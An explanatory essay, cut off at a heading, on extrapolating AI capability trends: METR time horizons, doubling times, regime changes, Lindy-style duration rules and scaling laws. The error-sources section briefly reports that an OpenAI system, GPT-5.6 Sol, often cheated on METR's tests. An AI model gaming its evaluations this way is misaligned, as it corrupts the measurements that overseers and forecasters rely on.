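# Extrapolating AI capability trends when the growth regime may change

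## What does it mean to extrapolate an AI capability trend?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve beyond the data. In AI, the quantity is usually a measure of what the best systems can do, and the forecast is often a date by which they will be able to do something they cannot do yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists trend extrapolation alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power as methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence. The review mainly uses that term to mean AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

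A forecaster can extrapolate an AI capability trend from a series of measurements and a growth model (a mathematical form for progress over time, such as an exponential), without a theory of intelligence or inside knowledge of AI companies. The forecaster assumes that progress will keep following that form throughout the forecast period, and much of the disagreement about such forecasts is about this assumption.

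### The two measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the series that forecasters most often extend. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

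For most tasks METR pays professionals to make timed attempts and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates. The AI system then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task of length t, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success drops off. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. (The logistic curve here runs across tasks of different lengths for a single AI system. It does not imply that progress over time is S-shaped.)

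An AI system with a horizon of 12 hours is typically several times faster than the human on the tasks it completes, so the horizon is not the time the system works alone. METR's human testers also come to each task with little context, as a new hire would, and most jobs contain work that no program can score, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system can do whatever a professional does in 12 hours.

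The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines each AI system's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because early systems score close to zero on it and later ones soon approach the maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a system's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope specific to the benchmark. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. Two systems that nobody has tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as results from other systems link the benchmarks.

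That scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every C and every D changes no predicted score, so Ho and colleagues had to pin the scale to one benchmark by convention, and the published index uses a different convention. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the published index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Only differences in points are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call one AI system twice as capable as another on this scale, and a steady trend is a gain of a fixed number of points a year.

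The two measures move together. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (a perfect fit would be 1). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to forecasts from either measure but cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. Steady growth in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

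### From data points to a doubling time

On an ordinary chart an exponential curve hugs the axis for years and then shoots up. Forecasters therefore plot the logarithm of the horizon, so that equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiplications and exponential growth becomes a straight line. They fit that line by linear regression:

log₂(h) = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of times the horizon doubles per day, so 1/b is the doubling time in days. The fit usually includes only AI systems that were the best when they were released.

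A trend can be estimated from just two points. In METR's (2026) Time Horizon 1.1 table, published in January with a revised set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and its GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. The horizon grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one doubling every 4.9 months. Regression instead uses all the points and picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them.

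A doubling time is constant only if growth is exponential. Where the pace has varied, the answer depends on which years the forecaster includes, and for the time horizon it depends on them heavily. METR's 2025 paper introducing the measure put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, on data since 2019. The January 2026 figures, with METR's intervals where it gave them, are these:

| Data from | Doubling time, older suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth per year at the newer figure |
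|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 on | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 on | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The windows overlap, so the estimate starting in 2019 averages the fast recent years with the slow early ones. Starting later brings the estimate closer to the current pace but leaves fewer data points, and METR's new series has only 11 frontier systems in all. It is disputed whether the slope really changed in 2024 or a few points just happen to suggest that it did.

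The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With both fits starting in 2023, METR's revision of its task suite shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks it likely that the added tasks differ somewhat in their spread of difficulty and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different trend.

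In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent time horizons by up to a fifth, but the long-run figures barely changed. Poleg, who charts METR's results on his own website, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026.

### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to know when an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours and 59 minutes. To get from 12 hours to 167, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8).

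At 89 days per doubling, the trend reaches a working month after 11 months, in January 2027. At 131 days it takes 16 months, until the middle of 2027, and at 207 days it takes 26 months, until the spring of 2028. All three forecasters used METR's data and the same growth model, yet their dates differ by more than a year on a forecast that looks only one to two years ahead.

The example also extrapolates beyond the measured range almost immediately. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and the target is ten times that. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

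METR has since expanded its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evaluation results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the additions include tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. By the same account, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The doubling times of 89, 131 and 207 days all predate this update, so they are based on shorter and less open-ended tasks.

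### Four sources of error

Each measurement is noisy. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. Starting from 5 hours, a working month is 5.1 doublings away, which takes 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Starting from 66 hours, it is 1.3 doublings away and takes less than six months. Taking the starting value from the fitted line instead of the latest point reduces the problem, because independent errors in a dozen points partly cancel.

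Some measurement errors do not average out across AI systems. The systems face largely the same tasks, so if METR has overestimated the length of the hardest ones, it has overestimated the horizons of the strongest systems most. METR thinks this is likely, but its uncertainty intervals don't account for it. Such an error would change the slope of the trend line, not just scatter the points around it. Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that often cheated on the tests, at anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. That gap is 4.6 doublings, more than the whole distance in the worked example.

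**Uncertainty about the slope.** Even if the true trend is a straight line, a few noisy data points give only a rough estimate of its slope. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts a time horizon of one working month between 13 and 20 months away. A small error in the slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended.

Statisticians draw these errors as a band around the fitted line. For a forecast at date t, the textbook variance is

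s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n the number of points, tᵢ their dates and t̄ the average date. The 1 stands for the noise in the future measurement. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which is why the band flares out like a trumpet. Leaving out the 1 gives the narrower band for the line itself.

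Every term in the formula depends on the true relation being a straight line and remaining one. METR instead computes its intervals with the bootstrap. It draws tasks and attempts at random from its results, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. This shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be selected. Both kinds of interval account only for noise and uncertainty in the slope, not for the possibility that a straight line was the wrong curve or that the line will bend next year.

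**Uncertainty about the form of the curve.** Growth may be superexponential, with a doubling time that shrinks, or it may follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential, slows after an inflection point and approaches a ceiling. The choice makes little difference over short periods. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month after 14 months, instead of 16 with a constant doubling time. Over longer periods the difference becomes extreme. On day 1,310 the plain exponential finishes its tenth doubling, while the superexponential horizon becomes infinite, because its shrinking doubling times add up to only 1,310 days.

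METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-curve because the data showed no sign of slowing. But it adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of slowing so far is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling might be.

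**Uncertainty about whether the regime will last.** A regime is a period in which the same causes produce growth of the same form and rate. A regime change, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in that form or rate. In the simplest case, the trend line rises at one slope until some date and at another afterward.

Anthropic's version of the ECI seems to show a kink. METR estimated in November 2026 that the scores of the company's AI systems had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A line fitted in September 2025 and extended by a year would have missed nearly half of the progress that followed. The uncertainty band around that line would not have accounted for the change, because it would have been calculated only from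 points before the kink.

A kinked line and a smoothly steepening curve can look alike in a dozen noisy data points, but they support different forecasts. After a kink, the new slope holds until something else changes, whereas superexponential growth keeps accelerating without any further change. Growth can also slow at a kink. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days for six months after February 2026 and then every 207 days, it would reach one working month 18 months after February 2026, rather than the 11 months it would take if the faster doubling continued.

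Ho and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they extended their own trend line. Their score for the best AI systems had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units by October 2028. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and something might slow the trend down. The regression supplied the interval around 0.55, but it gives no reason to expect the same rate in 2028.

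## Why should a past trend say anything about the future?

A fitted slope describes past measurements. Using it as a forecast requires a reason to expect the same slope later. Some arguments for expecting this rely only on the shape of the data or how long the trend has lasted, not on what drives AI progress.

### Many curves through the same points

Suppose three forecasters have only METR's time horizons for GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), which OpenAI released 29 months apart, and all expect the next 29 months to resemble those 29. The first assumes that the horizon will gain the same number of minutes again and predicts about 7 hours for January 2028. The second assumes that it will grow by the same factor again, 61, and predicts about 218 hours. The third assumes that the reciprocal of the horizon, which fell from 0.286 to 0.005, will keep falling at the same average rate.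 The reciprocal would then reach zero about two weeks after GPT-5's release, so this forecaster predicts an infinite horizon before the end of August 2025.

All three assumed that the future would resemble the past, but they disagreed about which feature of the past would stay the same. Two measurements can't settle that disagreement, though more can help. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 counts against the steady gain in minutes, which implied little more than 4 hours by then, and the predicted infinite horizon did not occur.

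But no amount of data leaves only one curve standing. If a curve f(t) passes through measurements at the dates t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, then so does

f(t) + c(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

for every value of c, because the added product is zero at each measured date. By choosing c, one can send the curve through any value at all in 2028. Real measurements are also noisy, so a candidate curve need not pass through the points exactly, and that lets in still more of them.

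Nobody would forecast from most of these curves. Statisticians prefer simple ones because a very flexible curve fits the noise. But how simple a curve looks depends on the quantity plotted. A logarithmic axis straightens exponential growth, and plotting the reciprocal straightens hyperbolic growth.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the 1950s and called it the new riddle of induction. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. If all emeralds are green, the first one examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

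The counterpart of "green" for the time horizon might be "doubles every 131 days", and the counterpart of "grue" might be "doubles every 131 days until the end of 2027 and every 400 days after that". Goodman argued that we can't reject the second description just because it mentions a date, since whether a description needs a date depends on one's vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention a date to explain what "green" means.

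As Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Goodman thought that Hume's older problem, why the past is any guide to the future at all, had no answer and needed none. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the accepted rules of logic, and Goodman wanted comparable rules for induction. His own proposal favoured "entrenched" terms, the ones people have often used in past predictions, which include "green" but not "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a later paper, argues that the proposal doesn't solve the riddle. The proposal would not settle much about AI in any case, because exponentials and S-curves are both entrenched. Forecasters have long used exponentials for computer chips and S-curves for epidemics.

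### Trends, laws and background facts

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a trend can't support forecasts the way a law of nature can. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, and scientists can test it repeatedly, while a statement about a trend only describes what happened at a particular time and place. Popper's example was population growth, which may continue for centuries and then change within a decade. He accepted that trends exist and that scientists can sometimes explain them. But a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so a forecaster who leaves out those conditions is treating the trend as a law.

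METR's doubling time is a trend in Popper's sense. It summarises a few years in which a handful of companies built AI systems, and nobody can rerun those years to see whether the doubling time would be the same.

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that facts about the domain justify every good inductive inference, and that no formal rule works everywhere. He compares two inferences of the same logical form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Only the bismuth inference is good, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

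Critics have replied that these licensing facts are themselves products of induction, so each justification needs another. Norton accepts that each inference relies on others but doesn't regard this as a defect, since scientific claims can support one another without a separate foundation. His theory answers Goodman's riddle, because chemistry gives a reason to project the colour of emeralds and none to project "grue". Whether or not the critics are right, a forecaster whose only evidence is eleven points on a logarithmic chart can't use the theory to justify extrapolating them. The forecaster would first have to show that AI progress is more like bismuth than like wax, for example by showing that its causes are few and stable.

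### A forecast from age alone

The essayist Scott Alexander thinks a past trend can inform a forecast even when the forecaster knows none of its causes. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he recommends assuming by default that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it already has. People had dated the era of scaling up AI systems from 2019, so it was seven years old, and Alexander expected it to last about seven more. He put the chance that the trend would end within two years at 22%.

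Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician of fractals, gave the name Lindy's Law to a version of the rule behind that number, after a delicatessen where comedians supposedly discussed how long careers would last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the rule by a different argument while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, and published it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Just as Copernicus had removed the Earth from its special place in the universe, Gott proposed that observers should not assume, without evidence, that they are seeing a thing at a special moment in its existence.

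Suppose the trend will last T years in total and is now t years old. If the present moment is a random point in its life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The probability of that is

P(lasts at least s more years, given age t) = t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median estimate of the time remaining is the trend's current age.

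Alexander calls the estimate an average in one place and a median in another, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the two versions of the rule are incompatible. If the median remaining life always equals the age, the chance of surviving to a date is inversely proportional to the total age at that date, and the average remaining life is infinite because a few very long lives dominate it. If the average remaining life always equals the age, the chance of survival is inversely proportional to the square of total age. A seven-year-old trend would then have a (7/9)², or 60%, chance of lasting two more years and a 40% chance of ending first, compared with Alexander's 22% under the median version.

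### Does Gott's argument work?

The physicist Carlton Caves has been the rule's most persistent critic. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that half of all trends in progress are in the first half of their lives, as is true of any large collection of things observed at random moments, however their lifespans vary. But this result applies to a trend whose age the observer doesn't know. Once the age is known, the forecaster should start with prior beliefs about lifespans, rule out every lifespan shorter than the present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If a forecaster knew that trends of this kind always last exactly eight years, a seven-year-old trend would have one year left, regardless of the Copernican principle.

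Gott also endorsed a Bayesian derivation that starts from a prior proportional to 1/T, which treats every order of magnitude of lifespan as equally likely. The chance of observing a trend at age t, given a total life of T, is also proportional to 1/T. Their product is proportional to 1/T², which again gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the trend lasts at least another s. Caves finds a mistake in this derivation too. Observers are more likely to come across long-lived processes because those are around for longer, so the calculation needs an extra factor of T. This factor cancels the 1/T from the chance of observing the trend at age t, leaving the original prior without lifespans shorter than t. Recovering Gott's rule then requires a prior proportional to 1/T², which Caves thinks is reasonable only for a process with no identifiable time scale.

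In December 1999, Caves had a list of his colleagues' dogs, including six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died. The bet shows how badly the rule does when we have relevant knowledge, such as roughly how long dogs live, but it is weak evidence about cases where we lack such knowledge.

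In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend the rule for those cases, pointing out that Gott himself defers to empirical information wherever it exists. Monton had changed his mind since *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), in which he and Sherri Roush argued that Gott's reasoning refutes itself. Against Caves, Monton and Kierland argue that the 1/T prior can be read as describing processes that exist now. On that reading, it already allows for the greater chance of encountering a long-lived process and needs no further correction. They concede that rationality doesn't require this reading. They mainly want to defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances a longer past makes a longer future more likely, even if t/(t + s) is the wrong formula.

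Monton and Kierland illustrate this with a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been erupting for minutes and another for years, and most people would be more surprised to see the second one stop. Alexander tells a similar story about the wait between eruptions. But Monton and Kierland admit that the intuition may have another source. Something that has lasted a long time probably has a durable cause, which will probably keep it going. This reasoning relies on an inferred explanation, not on age alone. An AI forecaster who uses it therefore still has to meet Popper's demand and say what conditions the trend depends on.

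### A better derivation

Ord found support for the rule without assuming that the present is a random moment. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate k, meaning a fixed probability per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted until now. If the forecaster knew k, the trend's age would be irrelevant. A trend with a hazard of 10% a year that lasts to its tenth year is as likely to end in that year as it was in its first.

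Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know k and considers every value from zero up to some maximum K equally likely. The chance of surviving to age t is the average of e^(−kt) over all those values:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term almost vanishes and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The chance that the trend lasts s more years is S(t + s)/S(t), which is then close to t/(t + s). So a trend can become more trustworthy with age even if the trend itself becomes no more robust, because each year of survival is evidence against the high hazard rates and lowers the forecaster's estimate of k. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for drawing balls from an urn of unknown composition, published in the early nineteenth century, has the same structure.

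Ord also considers hazards that rise with age. If the hazard is proportional to age but its scale is unknown, the chance of survival falls as the inverse square of total age, which again gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. This assumption may suit AI better if each year of growth takes a larger investment than the last. If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for adult humans, age no longer gives any advantage.

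The derivation has two conditions that a forecaster can check. The first is that the hazard rate k could be very close to zero. If the forecaster is sure that k exceeds some minimum, each extra year of age adds less to the trend's expected remaining life. Alexander grants that no process can grow forever, so the rule probably overstates the chance that an exponential trend lasts for many decades. The second condition is that Kt, the maximum hazard rate times the trend's age, is large, and a young trend may not meet it. If the forecaster is confident that the hazard is at most 0.5 a year, the full formula gives a 21% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, almost the same as Alexander's figure. For a trend only 1.7 years old, the full formula with that maximum gives 32%, while the simple rule gives 54%.

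### Calibrated but not accurate

Gott tested his rule on 44 New York plays that were running when his *Nature* paper appeared in May 1993. His prediction is usually an interval from 1/39 to 39 times the present age, which should contain the true remaining life 95% of the time. Ord reports that 42 of the plays had closed by 2016, all within their predicted intervals. Gott's success rate for 313 world leaders, given in *Space Longevity*, was 94.55%.

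For an AI trend that is seven years old, the same method predicts between 66 days and 273 years of further growth. Despite the impressive results above, a forecast this wide is too vague to help with most decisions, even though it will rarely be wrong.

Ord explains why such tests can succeed even when the rule is a poor guide. If you estimated once a year that everyone's remaining lifespan equals their current age, you would give ten-year-olds ten more years and ninety-year-olds ninety. Exactly half of your estimates would be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifespans. The estimates would therefore be calibrated, but most would be far off. Success across many plays and leaders therefore doesn't show that the rule gives a good probability for one particular trend at a known age.

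The philosopher Brian Weatherson also found an inconsistency. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), he imagines two plays, A and B, where A has been running longer. Say A has run for 100 weeks and B for 50. The rule gives A a two-thirds chance of running another 50 weeks, and B one half. But the plays have been running together for 50 weeks, so the rule also gives a one-half chance that both will run for another 50. Since this equals B's chance alone, A is certain to be running then if B is, which is absurd for two unrelated plays. If they are independent, the chance that both survive is one third.

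One reader replied to Weatherson that the rule applies to each play but not to the pair, because a pair can't have the same prior as its members. That removes the contradiction, but one then has to know which processes are basic before applying the rule. With AI this is far from obvious. Suppose that progress needs three inputs, each of which has been growing for seven years and will keep growing or stop independently of the others. By the rule, the chance that all three continue for two more years is (7/9)³, or 47%, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 53%. Applied to AI progress as a whole, the same rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends in that time.

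### When did the trend begin?

Alexander's figure doesn't clearly follow from his own explanation of the rule. He says that the median wait until a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since its last change. But he counts from 2019, or from 2017, which he gives as the date of GPT-1, OpenAI's early language model, and the trend may have last changed shape at some other time.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" systems, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The faster doubling in METR's data since 2024 may or may not mark a new regime. If one did begin with o1-preview, it was about 1.7 years old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives a 2/3.7 or 54% chance that it would end within two years. Other starting dates give other answers:

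| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012: a neural network, AlexNet, wins a major image-recognition contest | 13.6 years | 13% | 58% |
| 2017: Alexander's earlier date | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2019: usual date for the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| September 2024: o1-preview | 1.7 years | 54% | 15% |
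| October 2025: METR's later estimate of when Anthropic's systems began improving faster | 0.6 years | 77% | 6% |

The rows partly describe different trends. The general trend of AI systems getting better may well go back to 2012, and it can continue through many changes of pace, but the trend of the time horizon doubling every 89 days can't be older than the period in which it has done so. A forecaster who wants a date for a one-month time horizon is relying on that specific doubling time, so the formula needs its age rather than the age of AI progress in general. Someone who gives even odds to the 2019 and 2024 starting dates should average the two results, which gives a 38% chance of a break within two years.

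The figures at the bottom of the table are probably too high. Weatherson noted in July 2007 that Gott's rule gave the three-week-old iPhone an even chance of lasting only three more weeks. By the same reasoning, three weeks after o1-preview's release, the regime would have had an even chance of ending before the next frontier system came out. Although the hazard rate was unknown, everyone knew that companies take months to build such systems. Caves thinks an identifiable time scale like this overrides the rule, and capping the hazard rate is one way to include it.

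Forecasters also don't come across regimes at random moments. Monton and Kierland describe a tour bus that takes visitors to see a geyser start. The visitors would have watched the first few minutes however long the eruption lasted, so they can't infer its length from those minutes. Similarly, forecasters can recognize a growth regime only after several AI systems have fit the trend, perhaps after a year. If the regime had ended sooner, it would have looked like noise, and nobody would ask how long it will last. Its first year of survival is therefore weaker evidence that it will last than the formula assumes.

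The rule gives only the chance that a trend ends, and growth may be slower or faster afterwards. In the earlier worked example, a slowdown after six months delayed the arrival of a one-working-month time horizon from 11 months to 18. If the 89-day doubling time halved at that point instead, AI would reach that horizon in about nine months. So a sceptic can't treat a 54% chance of a break as a 54% chance of a plateau, and Alexander can't treat a 22% chance of a break as the probability that AI falls short of the trend. Either would need another reason to expect one direction over the other.

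### Who has to explain?

Alexander thinks the burden of proof lies with people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level of capability. If they have a model of what drives progress, he thinks they should present it and say where existing models go wrong. If not, they are treating AI as a black box, and he asks why they don't start from Lindy's law. Pointing out that all exponentials end is not enough, because this one could end next year or in twenty years.

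This is a fair answer to "never". That claim covers the whole future, and the obvious way to support it is to identify a limit and give reasons to think nothing will get around it. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. An engineer could have estimated how fast a ramjet can fly, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for a successor.

But many sceptics claim less than that. Someone who doubts that the 89-day doubling time will last until 2028 need not name a cause, since the duration rule already gives a substantial chance that it won't. Popper and Norton think the extrapolator should explain the trend, because a trend continues only while its conditions do. The extrapolator can answer that people often predict successfully before they can explain. Medieval scholars drew up tables of the tides at London Bridge centuries before Newton explained tides. But those scholars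 could check the pattern against thousands of tides, whereas AI forecasters have a single run of growth that hasn't ended.

Courts assign a burden of proof because a judge has to decide for one side even if the evidence is thin. Forecasters can give a probability instead, and then either side needs reasons to move away from the starting figure. The duration rule favours persistence over short horizons and a break over long ones. From May 2026 to January 2027, when the 89-day trend reaches a working month, the chance that the trend holds is 91% if it began in 2019 and 72% if it began with o1-preview. Over ten years those chances drop to 41% and 15%. The trend is more likely than not to hold until 2033 on the first starting date and until about the beginning of 2028 on the second, because by then it will have lasted twice as long as it has now. Anyone who expects a break before that date needs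 stronger reasons than someone who expects the trend to continue, and the reverse is true for later dates.

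## Does knowing what drives the trend justify more confidence?

Popper argued that trends last only as long as the conditions behind them, so a forecaster has to say what those conditions are. A widely accepted explanation of AI progress is that companies spend money on computing power, usually called compute, and use it with data and better algorithms to train neural networks to predict text with fewer errors. Further training turns those networks into AI systems that do well on tests. If so, the trend should continue as long as its inputs keep growing at their present rates.

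Knowing what drives the trend is a better reason to extrapolate it than the trend's age. But the explanation depends on a chain of claims, some much better established than others.

### From spending to lower prediction error

Companies know what a chip costs and how many operations it performs per second, so they can calculate fairly directly how much compute their spending will buy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or roughly a billionfold by 2024. Public data after 2024 are scarce. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than finished products. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, so spending on compute also pays for the search for better algorithms.

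The link from compute to prediction error is a scaling law, a fitted relation between the resources used in training and the network's average error, called its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. The relation held over about seven orders of magnitude.

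Kaplan's team also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their network 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and concluded that network size and training data should grow equally, each about 3.2-fold. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. To test their conclusion, they built Chinchilla, which outperformed a DeepMind network four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

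A very regular curve led to bad advice about larger networks. The regularity was real, but it applied only to one way of training, and the numbers changed when the method did. In this case the correction helped developers, because they could get more out of the same compute.

Hoffmann's team also fitted a curve that bends:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is a floor on the loss, set by the unpredictability in text that no network can remove. The fitted values put Chinchilla's loss at 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. If those values are right, extra compute could lower the loss by at most 13%, whereas Kaplan's formula predicted a further 11% reduction for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI later tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit and found inconsistencies in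 it, so the floor is uncertain too.

### From lower error to capability

AI systems can keep becoming more capable even if their loss cannot fall below some minimum. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds in 90%. Because a tiny improvement in average error can greatly raise the success rate, researchers have to measure a system's abilities separately rather than infer them from its loss.

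Epoch AI tried to bridge this gap in 2023 with a forecast called the Direct Approach. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, Epoch used the Chinchilla law to estimate how much scientific text a judge would have to read before recognising that an AI system had written it. If the judge needs more than a typical paper, the system is considered as good as a human scientist. Epoch combined this estimate with projections of compute and algorithms, and arrived at a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2025. But the law described errors on internet text, not scientific papers, and Epoch had to extend it far beyond the range where it had been measured. The dates also moved considerably when Convergence Analysis varied two inputs that Epoch had chosen by judgement, which were how slowly human judges recognise AI writing and how much text the system must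 produce without being recognised.

Researchers can also compare compute with test results directly, without using loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Most of those horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, though, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Correcting for the largest Llama systems having too little data for their size removed only part of this flattening.

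Cunningham and colleagues use a steeper relation. Across the AI systems in Epoch's data, ten times the compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. As a rule of thumb, five points double the 80% time horizon, so 15 points multiply it by eight, nearly three times the increase Whitfill and colleagues found. Systems in Epoch's data may differ in their algorithms as well as their compute, which could explain some of the gap. Neither estimate covers reinforcement learning well. Developers have published few scaling laws for this later stage of training, in which they reward a system for completing tasks.

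Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of the chain to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as a residual, the improvement that more compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate technological progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 each year. They also cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, algorithmic progress would slow when compute stopped growing, even if researchers had just as many good ideas.

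### What happens if compute slows down?

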